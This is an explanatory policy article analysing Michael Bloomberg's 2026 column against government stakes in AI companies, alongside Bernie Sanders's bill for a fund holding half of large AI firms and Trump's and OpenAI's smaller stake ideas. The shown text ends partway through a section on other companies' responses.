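# Trump, Sanders and public ownership of AI companies: Michael Bloomberg's July 2026 argument examined

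## What Bloomberg wrote, and what prompted it

In his July 20, 2026 opinion column, *Government-Owned AI Is a Terrible Idea*, Michael Bloomberg argues against public ownership of artificial intelligence companies. He was responding to two politicians. That June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a self-described democratic socialist, had proposed a law that would give the public half of every large AI company. President Donald Trump had spoken favorably of a public stake in such companies, without setting its size or terms. Bloomberg rejects both ideas. He writes that Karl Marx is smiling, and he predicts that government shareholding would bring cronyism, in which businesses gain advantages through political connections or loyalty instead of merit.

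Bloomberg founded Bloomberg LP, a financial information and media company, in 1981 and is its majority owner. He was mayor of New York City from 2002 to 2013. He later ran against Sanders, among others, for the Democratic presidential nomination. According to PolitiFact's *Michael Bloomberg*, he entered the race on November 24, 2019 and left it on March 4, 2020. Bloomberg, who criticizes both parties in the column, has been a Democrat, a Republican, an independent and then a Democrat again. The column appeared in Bloomberg Opinion, which is part of his company.

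### Shares, votes and funds

An equity stake is part ownership of a company through shares, and it normally brings a claim on profits and a vote. The US government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel, having taken 9.9% of the company in August 2025. By early July 2026, Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), during a broad rally in chip stocks.

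Shareholders elect a company's directors and vote on some major decisions, so an owner with enough votes can control the company. An owner can also give up that power. The US government, for example, has billions of dollars in Intel. Tierney (2025), in *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, points out that the government became the largest single holder of Intel's common stock but agreed by contract to vote as Intel's management directs.

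Dilution is the fall in existing owners' percentage when a company issues new shares to someone else. Suppose an investor owns ten of a company's 100 shares. If the company issues 100 new shares to the Treasury, she still has ten shares, but her stake drops from 10% to 5%. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (the Sanders bill) would use this method, requiring companies to issue new shares until the Treasury held half. To give the government only 5%, the company would instead issue a little over five new shares, and the investor's stake would drop from 10% to 9.5%.

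A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that invests in assets such as shares on behalf of the public. Alaska built one from oil revenue fifty years ago, and it paid residents $1,000 each in 2025. Some funds pay for services instead of sending checks. Texas and New Mexico have used theirs mainly for education (Fortune, 2026).

A golden share gives a government a veto over certain company decisions, even if it owns almost none of the business. A government could use one to stop a steelmaker from closing a mill. The Washington Examiner's *Trump buys Intel but sells out free enterprise* lists golden shares in steelmakers among the Trump administration's interventions, alongside the Intel purchase. The Intel purchase is nearly the opposite arrangement, since it gave Washington a large investment without an independent vote.

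### From June 1 to July 20

The events that led to the column took seven weeks.

- June 1: Sanders made his proposal twice in one day, in a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, and in a Senate speech that the Congressional Record printed as *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026).
- June 5: Trump told reporters on Air Force One that he was looking at ways to make the public a partner in AI companies.
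- June 18: Sanders introduced his bill. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, took the figure in that title from the companies' current valuations.
- July 2: The Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) based its price on OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March.
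- July 20: Bloomberg's column appeared. The date comes from Roytburg (2026), in *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make 'George Orwell blush'*, who wrote on Tuesday, July 21 that it had come out on Monday.

When Bloomberg wrote, Sanders had a bill, while Trump had only made remarks. The OpenAI offer was even less definite. Reuters said in a story carried by CTV News that it could not immediately verify the Financial Times report, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary.

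The idea predated June. In April, OpenAI had outlined a Public Wealth Fund in a policy paper, which would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Sanders quoted that proposal in his article and again on the Senate floor to show that the industry had already endorsed the principle. When a reporter reminded Trump of Sanders's plan, he answered that he had been talking about the subject for a year. Bloomberg was also not the first to link the two men. On the day of Trump's remarks, Fortune (2026) called this the strangest political convergence of the year.

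The column was more urgent because, in those same weeks, the administration was deciding which AI models the companies could release. In late June, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 after a request from the administration. Its rival Anthropic had just suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order, which Washington lifted on June 30. If the government had held shares in these companies, it would have been deciding whether businesses it partly owned could release their products.

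### The argument in seven claims

Bloomberg does not number his points, but they fall into a clear order.

1. The public already benefits from AI. People use chatbots, banks detect fraud, doctors fight disease, farmers raise yields and pension funds manage their portfolios with it, and Bloomberg expects far more to come.

2. Wider share ownership and tax revenue will spread the gains further. As AI companies sell shares on the stock market, Bloomberg argues, more people will receive part of their profits. Growth should also bring in more tax, which governments can spend on education, job training and support for people who lose their jobs to AI. If the companies pay too little, Congress should fix the tax code.

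3. Government shareholding breeds favoritism. Companies stop competing on the quality of their products and start competing for political favor, through connections and lobbying budgets. Regulators' decisions suffer too. And the more taxpayer money a company holds, the more reason its managers have to prefer politically safe choices to risky ones that might pay off handsomely.

4. Bailouts follow. Once the companies have grown too big and bloated to fail, the public will have to rescue them.

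5. Large firms entrench themselves. They already have the lawyers and lobbyists to shape rules against startups, and a government that is part owner as well as regulator would make this easier. Bloomberg expects less innovation and consumer choice as a result, along with lower wages and higher prices.

6. Politics may distort what AI systems tell people. Many AI companies run what Bloomberg calls speech platforms, so a government with a hand in them could censor, watch its citizens or spread propaganda. He thinks this danger will grow as the systems become more capable.

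7. Both parties should therefore refuse.

The first two claims are meant to show that public stakes are unnecessary, and the next four that they are harmful. A supporter of public stakes could accept the first claim and still support them. Sanders asked on June 1 who would own and control AI and who would profit from it, and using a chatbot to get a better harvest doesn't give a farmer any ownership of the company that sells it. The second claim is a more direct answer to Sanders because it offers other ways for the money to reach the public.

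Bloomberg gives more prediction than evidence about the harms of government ownership. He writes that competition "can break down" when government becomes a shareholder, then in the next sentence describes the damage as already happening. His one historical example is America's defense industry, which he calls inefficient. But private investors own the big American defense contractors, and the government is their main customer, often nearly their only one. The example is therefore relevant to what happens when business and government grow close, but it provides little evidence about government shareholding. He also calls Washington's existing stakes in technology companies misguided, without examining how any of them has turned out.

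A larger gap is that Bloomberg never mentions votes. He calls government an "owner", a "part owner" and a "shareholder" as though these words settled how much power it would have, and he applies them alike to the 50% that Sanders wants and the 5% that OpenAI reportedly offered. But his four harms don't all require the same kind of ownership. A financial stake alone could give officials a motive to favor or rescue a company, even if they had signed away their votes as they did at Intel. Controlling what a chatbot tells its users would take more, such as board seats, a veto or pressure from regulators, and regulators can pressure companies in which the state owns nothing. Entrenchment depends heavily on which companies the scheme includes and whether it leaves out smaller rivals.

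Other critics share Bloomberg's worry about a regulator that is also an owner. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* reports their objection that a government's wish to protect the value of its shares conflicts with its duty to police the company.

### Whom each phrase targets

Bloomberg doesn't name Sanders or Trump, instead calling them "Vermont's socialist senator" and "the president". His sharpest phrases have different targets, and readers can easily mistake whom one is about.

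Bloomberg's line about Marx applies to both parties. It ends the column's opening paragraph, right after he complains that both parties see dollar signs and neither is thinking about the long term. He first mentions Sanders and Trump in the next paragraph.

Bloomberg uses the phrase "smoke-filled backroom" to describe what a market becomes under government shareholding in general. He doesn't mention Trump, Sanders or either party in that sentence. His passage on propaganda is similarly broad, and he introduces it with "Whatever one's view of the current administration". He criticizes OpenAI separately, calling its reported offer a red flag because he suspects that large firms want the government as a partner against their smaller competitors.

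Bloomberg's closing warning is only about the White House. He writes that it is contemplating "enormous new powers" for the government, at a risk to the economy, freedom and democracy. Directly after that, he mentions Marx for the second time ("Marx would love it"). The warning leaves out Sanders's plan, even though that plan would take ten times the share that OpenAI reportedly offered. In the last line, Bloomberg asks both parties to reject the idea.

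That ending may explain how the press received the column. Fortune's headline the next day presented it as an attack on Trump's plan, and Roytburg wrote that the Marx remark concerned "the centrally planned economy on offer". Bloomberg does not use that phrase or say which of Marx's ideas he has in mind.

Two of Bloomberg's statements about other people need small corrections. He presents Trump's phrase "a beautiful thing" as praise for federal shareholding in the AI industry. In the transcript, Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026), Trump is answering a reporter who asked whether Americans would receive dividends, and he applies the phrase to making the public partners in an AI "revolution". Bloomberg's reading was common. The headline of Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026) also linked the phrase to a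 government stake. Trump had also boasted of the Intel stake a few minutes earlier, when a reporter asked about government ownership. The difference still matters somewhat, because households would be the shareholders if companies gave them shares directly, whereas much of Bloomberg's case is about what happens when the government is a shareholder.

He also writes that Democrats and Republicans have offered little criticism of their own side. Sanders is an independent senator, so the description fits him only loosely. At least one prominent figure on the Republican side did object. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly opposed federal equity stakes on June 5, the day of the president's remarks. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reported that Sacks also warned against nationalization, in which the state takes full ownership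 or control of a private company. Sacks directed the insult in that headline at Sanders, but his objection to equity stakes also applied to Trump's idea.

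## Sanders's plan: half of each large AI company, by law

Sanders's 38-page bill differs in several places from what he has said about it. For example, companies would owe more tax whenever they issued new shares, though he calls it a one-time tax. The bill also applies to many more companies than the few famous AI companies he names in his speeches.

### Why Sanders wants half

Sanders's moral argument begins with the material that companies used to train their AI models. In his New York Times article, he writes that some of the world's wealthiest people have essentially stolen books, songs, journalism, computer code, scientific research and online conversations by using them without permission or payment. He argues that because humanity's collective knowledge made AI possible, humanity should share in the wealth. The bill would have Congress declare AI a public resource.

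The idea of collecting the public's share as stock came from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. Their paper *Sharing the Algorithm* proposed a tax that AI companies would pay in shares instead of cash. They also hoped that public shareholders would make companies give more attention to harms such as discrimination by algorithms. In GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Bearer-Friend says Sanders built his legislation on their idea, though they never set a rate.

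In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, the interviewer asks Sanders how much $1,000 a year would help people if AI permanently changed the economy. Sanders answers that 50% public representation at every major AI company matters more than the money, because the public's representatives could then refuse harmful projects. His office adds that Americans must be able to slow AI down.

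The argument from collective knowledge supports some public claim on AI companies, but it gives no reason to set that claim at half. Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not envision a controlling interest. They write that a higher rate gives the public more say and more compensation but may drive away private investment. The argument also fits some companies better than others. The bill covers companies that make network equipment for data centers, which took nothing from novelists, as well as companies that trained chatbots on novels, which did. Although people all over the world wrote the training material, the payments would go only to people in the United States.

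### Which companies the bill covers

A corporation or partnership would owe the tax if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI, counting four kinds of business together. Companies under common ownership count as one. The U.S. Senate text defines the four as follows:

- AI data centers: sites that develop or run AI models at scale, along with other large sites that meet certain tests of power and cooling.
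- AI computing infrastructure: chips, and computers, networking equipment and storage systems that contain them, for use in AI data centers or in training or running models at scale.
- AI services: developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 operations, or individual calculations. That is a one followed by 25 zeros. The Treasury would adjust the number every year as training methods improved.
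- Advanced robotics: researching or making machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks with some independence from human control.

The $200 million refers to gross receipts, roughly a company's sales before costs, so a company could owe the tax while losing money. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* lists Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would have to pay, a much wider group than chatbot developers. It could even include some companies that do no AI work, because a data center qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-powered server racks or liquid cooling. A large site that runs engineering simulations could meet that test.

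The government would find these companies partly through their customers. Large buyers of AI equipment and services would have to report their purchases and the sellers' names to the Internal Revenue Service. According to the U.S. Senate summary of the bill, the threshold is $25 million in purchases.

### How the shares would change hands

A company with 100 shares, all in private hands, would have to create 100 more for the fund, because the bill requires the fund's shares to be new. It would also have to give the fund more shares whenever it issued stock to anyone else.

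| Step | Private owners' shares | Fund's shares | Fund's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| The company issues 100 shares to the fund | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The company later gives its staff 10 shares | 110 | 100 | 47.6% |
| The company issues 10 more to the fund | 110 | 110 | 50% |

The last two steps would repeat as long as the company kept issuing shares to employees or investors. Stock options that employees received before the law passed would also count once employees exercised them. The tax is therefore "one-time" only for shares that exist when it begins.

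A company with several classes of stock would have to issue the fund as many shares of each class as already exist. That includes the special shares with extra votes that some founders use to keep control. The bill also overrides any company rule that limits the number of shares or requires shareholders to approve new ones.

The repeated tax would fall hardest on companies that need to raise money. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, with the fund and the private owners each holding half. A new investor then buys $20 billion of new shares. The company is now worth $220 billion, and the fund's half has grown from $100 billion to $110 billion even though the fund paid nothing. That $10 billion comes from the earlier private owners, whose shares are now worth $90 billion. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, describes AI companies as "cash-hungry",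 and the bill would give them good reason to borrow instead of selling shares.

If a company paid too little, the target would rise from 50% to 60%. In the example above, the initial transfer would grow from 100 new shares to 150, since 150 is 60% of 250. A company that filed no return would owe an extra $1 million, a trivial sum for a business of this size.

Owners would very likely sue. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect them to argue that diluting their stakes takes their property, for which the Constitution requires payment. They also expect owners to call the plan a "direct tax", which Congress must divide among the states by population. Their later essay, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, cites a 1929 decision in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The decision supports taxes in forms other than cash, but it doesn't settle whether Congress may take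 half the ownership of a company. If a court ordered compensation at market value, the government would have to buy the shares it had planned to get for free.

### Breaking up mixed companies

Many companies that develop AI earn most of their money from other businesses. Alphabet, for example, makes the Gemini models but gets most of its revenue from advertising. Sanders conceded in his article that a public stake in such a company would be "complicated".

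The bill's solution is to break these companies up. Within 90 days of enactment, an AI business would have to stand alone. It could not conduct other business, finance other businesses, share directors or officers with a non-AI company, or enter a joint venture with one. An entity with other lines of business could not hold it. That last rule might force Microsoft to give up its investment in OpenAI, although the bill does not specify how large a holding counts. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the separation, and missing the deadline would not delay the tax. The fund would receive half of the AI business only.

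Ninety days is very little time for a split, which usually takes large companies many months to plan and complete. Companies would also have to decide which parts of their business count as AI. Google's search engine and Tesla's cars both use AI models, but the bill gives no method for dividing products that combine AI with something else. Bearer-Friend and Polcz had described a gentler option, in which a company would move its AI assets into a separate entity and give the public a share of that entity. They warned that the company could then manipulate the value of the public's stake, because there would be no outside shareholders with the same kind of interest to monitor it.

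A company could not easily avoid the bill by moving abroad. Tax law would still treat a foreign company that took over an American AI company as American if the AI company's old owners held more than half of the buyer. The same would apply if executives ran the business mainly from the United States and it had significant operations there, such as a quarter of its employees. The bill makes an exception for a group that already does substantial business in its new home country.

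These rules can stop existing companies from leaving, but they cannot make anyone invest in new ones. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* warns that once a government has taken shares, investors may expect it to do so again and leave before it does. This worry is more serious at Sanders's rate, because investors would fear losing half their stake.

### Votes and board seats

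The Commission would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the Commission's seven members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders.

With exactly half the votes, the Commission could block any decision that needed a majority of shares, such as a merger, but could not approve one alone. Board elections might give it more power. In his June 1 speech, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board, but the bill instructs the Commission to fill as many seats as the fund's shares entitle it to. In contested elections at American companies, the candidates with the most votes usually win, and private shareholders rarely all vote the same way, so a single owner with half the votes could often win every seat. The bill does not limit the Commission to half the seats, though the Commission might interpret the instruction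 that way.

The fund's directors would work toward five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. None of these requires a company to make as much money as it can. Directors normally owe a duty to the company and its shareholders, who can sue if they breach it. The bill lets the fund's directors pursue the five goals even when this hurts the company financially, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that other directors who voted with them would have the same protection.

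Under Sanders's bill, the fund's directors could slow AI by voting to delay a profitable product because it threatened jobs or safety. Private shareholders who lost money could not sue the directors over the delay. The bill does not limit the pace of research or require licenses for new models. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders told reporters that board members could work to stop decisions that might cause widespread job losses. The directors' votes would not slow foreign competitors in which the fund held no shares.

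Some people who share the senator's goals expect ownership to have the opposite effect. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that a government with shares in Nvidia would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener. They add that American public pension funds' duty to earn returns outweighs any wish to direct companies in the public interest.

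The bill deals with part of this problem, since its directors would have no such duty to put returns first. But annual payments would rise and fall with the value of the shares, so a decision that protected workers at the expense of profit could also shrink everyone's check, and voters might hold that against the Commission.

The plan would also give one owner votes at competing companies. The bill forbids the Commission to use those votes in any way that coordinates the companies' conduct. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the fund's directors at every company must pursue the same goals. The objection is reasonable, because if directors at two competitors each voted to delay a product for safety reasons, it would be hard to tell a shared policy from coordination.

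### Where $1,000 a person would come from

Since the fund would own half of each company, the $7 trillion estimate from Sanders's office implies that the AI businesses are together worth about $14 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus administrative costs. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people. Reason's headline wrongly calls this annual payment monthly.

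Checks of that size would use up the entire $350 billion. Sanders also wants the fund to support health care, education and housing, and any money for those would have to come out of the same amount unless the companies grew. Congress would also have to approve spending on the checks. The estimate uses the companies' valuations from before any such law, and investors would probably pay less for companies whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

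It is also unclear how the fund would get the cash. Shares produce money when a company pays dividends or when the owner sells. Roll Call reported that Sanders said the payments would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Every share of the same class receives the same dividend, so for the fund to collect $350 billion on its half, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion in total. The fund's directors could push for higher dividends, but this would take money from companies that are still spending heavily to grow.

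Selling shares is the other obvious way to fund the payments. Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell its stock, but the bill only bars payments that *require* a sale, which seems to leave the Commission free to sell by choice. In their essay, Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund could regularly sell shares without reducing its influence over the companies. That might work for small sales, but not if sales had to cover the whole payment. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake in existing shares would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, reducing the voting power that Sanders values most.

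The two professors had earlier proposed that a public fund keep its shares and borrow against them. The fund would keep its votes, but at $350 billion a year its debt would grow quickly, and it would owe interest. The Sanders bill does not mention borrowing.

### Who would bear the losses

Sanders's office writes that if AI companies lost value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." Sanders told the Associated Press, in an interview that Newsday carried, that the public would lose nothing even if the AI bubble burst.

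This is wrong as far as losing money goes. When a company's value falls, its shareholders bear the loss, and the public would be the largest shareholder. If the AI businesses fell from $14 trillion to $7 trillion, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion, as much as all the private owners combined. The annual payment would drop to about $500 a person.

Sanders could defend a narrower claim, that a crash could not cost the government any purchase money because it would pay nothing for the shares. The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue failing AI companies. Bearer-Friend told GW Today that the fund would be "all just gravy", because it would add to existing taxes without replacing any. But this is only true until people begin to depend on the money. If Congress had used the fund to pay for health care, a crash would force it to cut care or find the money elsewhere.

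The danger is greater because the fund would hold shares in only one industry. The economist Dean Baker, who admires Sanders, thinks AI is probably in a massive bubble. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he notes that Nvidia's market value peaked at about 20% of America's annual economic output, whereas Microsoft's stayed below 6% in the technology bubble of the late 1990s. He would prefer that companies in every industry turn over nonvoting shares as a form of corporate income tax. That would spread the risk but give the public none of the control Sanders wants.

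AI could also succeed without making the fund rich. The Windfall Trust observes that the profits might go to suppliers or to businesses that use AI, and that consumers might receive much of the benefit. The bill covers important suppliers, including chipmakers and data centers, so it would capture some of those profits, but not the gains of a hospital or retailer that used cheap AI to cut costs.

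### Are Alaska and Norway good models?

Sanders presents his fund as a familiar idea and cites Alaska and Norway as his main examples. Alaska's fund holds $91 billion, according to Schena, and has paid residents since 1982, with a payment of $1,200 set for 2026. Norway's fund, built from oil wealth, is now worth more than $2 trillion, according to Sanders. He argues that Norway chose to use its oil to improve life for everyone instead of enriching a few executives. He says AI draws on a public resource "far more valuable than oil".

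Critics reply that the public already owned the oil. DeHaven (2026) writes in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund* that both governments used revenue from resources they owned or controlled. Neither built its fund by taxing away half of private companies' stock or putting political directors on their boards. In their law article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds as precedents, but acknowledge that those funds buy their shares and that collecting shares through a tax is the most unusual feature of their proposal.

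Supporters can reply that the public has a claim on the data used to train AI. A piece in Bloomberg Law, a news service owned by Michael Bloomberg's company, treats publicly available data as a collective resource and Alaska as the obvious precedent for taxing its use. The comparison has some moral force, but Alaska had a legal right to its oil before anyone drilled. The public has no similar right to the world's books and songs, many of which belong to individual authors. Sanders can defend his tax without one, since governments tax many things they don't own, but Alaska and Norway then provide less support for it.

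A more practical difference, according to the Hoover Institution, is that AI's value depends on private companies continuing to innovate. Announcing a tax doesn't shrink an oil field, but it may shrink an AI company if engineers or investors leave. Reason (2026) points out that Sanders strongly opposes the drilling that paid for both funds. That may be awkward for him, but it doesn't affect whether a fund can work.

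Norway is also far more cautious with its money. Its fund invests entirely abroad, and the government may normally use no more than 3% of the fund's value each year, according to the World Socialist Web Site, which attacks both the fund and Sanders's plan from the left. Because the money is invested abroad, a slump at home does less damage to Norway's savings. Sanders's fund would stay invested in AI companies and pay out 5% a year. At Norway's 3%, a $7 trillion fund would provide about $600 a person each year.

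### Where the bill stands

Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, on June 18, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day. By mid-August, the Senate's record showed no further action and no other sponsor. Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

The public is more receptive. Schena cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans agreed that AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. Sanders told NPR that the bill could pass only after voters elected more people willing to stand up to the industry.

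The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sanders could then reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it would receive a new number and start over in committee.

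## Trump's plan: negotiated stakes without fixed terms

Trump has published nothing comparable to the Sanders bill. His plan, as news reports call it, consists of a few answers to reporters and private talks described by anonymous sources. By early December 2026, no leading AI developer had announced that it had given or sold shares to the government. The newest idea at the White House was a stake in Nvidia, the chipmaker that supplies much of the AI industry.

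### What Trump said on June 5

Reporters asked Trump about government stakes in AI companies twice aboard Air Force One, according to the transcript that Senate Democrats published. When first asked whether he was considering them, he talked about the Intel deal and said he should be a stockbroker, and another reporter then asked about basketball.

Minutes later, a reporter asked whether he had discussed equity stakes with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Trump said there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public the companies' partner. He said he had spoken with all the companies and would meet them soon. When a reporter asked which companies would come, he said, "All the big ones." He said "We'll see" about whether Americans would receive dividends.

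He gave no percentage, legal basis, voting rule or payout. He also didn't mention a fund or say whether the government or individual Americans would own the shares.

His main reason was public opinion. If Americans benefited from AI's success, he said, "they're going to like it better". He also wanted the country to keep its lead over China. He returned to public opinion in the Oval Office on June 10, saying he expected the companies to give something back to the public and thought this would make AI very popular (Erickson, Hunnicutt and Rozen, 2026, *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed that week, half of Americans feared that they or someone in their household could lose a job because of AI.

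Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes a different motive to Trump, the desire for profit. His boast about Intel supports that reading, and he may well have both motives. But they would lead to different deals. A president who wanted AI to be popular would have reason to get shares or checks to households quickly, whereas one who wanted a profit might have the Treasury hold the shares until they rose in value.

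Much of the coverage was more definite than Trump had been. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, wrote that Trump had said the government might take direct stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In the transcript, the only person who lists companies is a reporter asking who is coming to the meeting. Axios described the idea as a small stake, although Trump hadn't mentioned a size. The figures then circulating, from 1% to 5%, were what industry supporters of the idea might accept.

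NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* went furthest, describing his remarks as a call for "partial nationalization", though Trump had said nothing about taking control. Reporters did have some basis for writing about government stakes, because the first question was about them and Trump answered with an example of one.

### The meeting Trump announced

Trump said that the executives would come to the White House "probably next week". According to NOTUS, a news outlet that covers Washington, the companies' leaders learned of the visit from his remarks. Four days later, the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported that no meeting was scheduled. One of its sources guessed that Trump had probably discussed the idea with one person and exaggerated.

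A former Trump aide told the Examiner that this missed the point. The aide said the president often announces things to make them happen, and described the remarks as an "opening move" in negotiations. The aide expected the executives to come eventually, because Trump could otherwise "turn off the money".

*Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump said on June 10 that the meeting would go ahead and that he now expected "the top 12 or 15 executives". He did meet several of them a week later, but at a working lunch during the G7 summit in France. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that they discussed an American-led effort to coordinate AI standards across countries.

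The companies went to the White House on August 4, again for a different purpose. *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* (Schwartz and Palazzolo) reported that the administration had invited company staff to review a voluntary procedure for submitting new models to the government before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that took part. By early December there was still no public sign that Trump had held the meeting about shares.

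### How the idea reached the White House

Trump's claim that he had been discussing the idea for a year is plausible. On February 3, 2025, two weeks into his second term, he signed an executive order directing the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to draw up a plan for a sovereign wealth fund within 90 days. The plan was to cover how to finance and govern the fund and whether it would need new legislation. The order did not create a fund, mention AI companies, or give any official the power to take shares in them.

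Altman first pitched government shareholding in AI companies directly to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, published the day before Trump's remarks. He raised it again with senior officials in the weeks before the article. A Bloomberg News story, carried by the Miami Herald as *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*, adds that his early proposal included donating equity alongside other AI companies to start a fund. The 2026 talks also centered on companies handing over shares voluntarily, according to Fortune.

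WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) treats the 2025 order as the framework for a stake in OpenAI. This gives the order too much credit, because in June 2026 the administration still had no official stake size, legal mechanism or terms. The order shows that Trump wanted a national fund before the argument about AI ownership became public, but not that he had worked out how AI companies would contribute.

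OpenAI published its version in April 2026 in a paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds directly to citizens. It left policymakers and the industry to work out where the fund's first assets would come from. That is the hardest part of the proposal, because the fund can't distribute anything without assets. OpenAI's later offer can be read as a first answer to that question.

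Altman also took the idea to Sanders. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that the two met in the senator's office at Altman's request, just after Sanders announced his plan. Altman told him that he too wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support 50%. The senator's spokesman said afterwards that Altman had not committed to any of Sanders's main points.

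### OpenAI's reported 5% offer

The Financial Times reported on July 2 that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, the first figure attached to the idea. The government would pay nothing, according to The Next Web, and a new public wealth vehicle would hold the shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* adds that Altman proposed that every leading American AI developer contribute the same percentage. The model was Alaska's fund, which pays residents annually.

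The table sets these reported terms beside what Trump had said a month earlier.

| | Trump's remarks, June 5 | OpenAI's reported offer, July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | Not mentioned | 5% |
| Companies | "All the big ones" | Every leading American AI developer |
| Holder of the shares | "The American public" | A new public wealth vehicle |
| Price | Not mentioned | Nothing |
| Votes | Not mentioned | No terms published |
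| Payments to citizens | "We'll see" | Perhaps annual, as in Alaska |

Axios mentioned that the shares could also go into "Trump accounts," the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Most adults would then receive nothing directly. Congress would probably also have to change the rules, because it limited those accounts to low-cost funds that track the broad stock market. A fund like Alaska's would pay adults too, but its managers would presumably decide how to vote the shares.

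Trump said on June 10 that the public would become "very rich". At OpenAI's March valuation, the 5% stake was worth about $42.6 billion, or $125 for each American. NOTUS put Anthropic's value at $900 billion, so a matching stake there would bring the total to roughly $260 a person. If a fund paid out 5% of the shares' value each year, as the Sanders bill allows, each person would receive about $13. Even if the shares rose fivefold, as Intel's nearly did, the yearly payment would be only about $65.

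Getting more companies to join would increase the payments. A 5 percent stake in all the AI businesses that Sanders wants to tax, at his office's valuation, would support payments of about $100 a year. The money might still be worth having, and the government would have paid nothing for it, but stakes of this size could not replace the wages of people who lost their jobs to AI.

OpenAI could gain politically from such an arrangement. The Financial Times, quoted by the German site neunetz.com (2026), wrote that the company was trying to clear political obstacles by giving the administration a financial interest, and that the stake could secure good relations with the White House and answer political anger by sharing the wealth from AI. The timing fits this explanation, because OpenAI had just delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

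Some people in the industry suspected another motive, telling the Washington Examiner in June that OpenAI wanted government support as protection against failure. "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you," one said. OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to figures first reported by The Information and cited by Lichtenberg. The Examiner's sources were not neutral judges, however, since they were anonymous and at least one worked elsewhere in the industry. A gift of shares would not oblige the government to rescue OpenAI, but it would make a rescue more tempting because the public would lose money if the company failed.

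Bloomberg called the offer a red flag because he suspects that large companies want the government as a partner against smaller ones. The reported terms only partly support that suspicion. It would have been odd for OpenAI to propose that Anthropic and Google give the same share if it wanted an advantage over them. But a proposal limited to leading developers would leave out startups, so the government would profit when the established companies did well and gain nothing when a newcomer took their customers. Bloomberg's suspicion is therefore reasonable, but nothing in the reported terms would stop a startup from competing, and officials could do much to remove the danger by separating the people who manage the shares from those who write the rules.

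### What the other companies said

The Financial Times wrote that it was unclear whether other developers would be willing to match the 5%. Those developers' public comments did little to clarify this.

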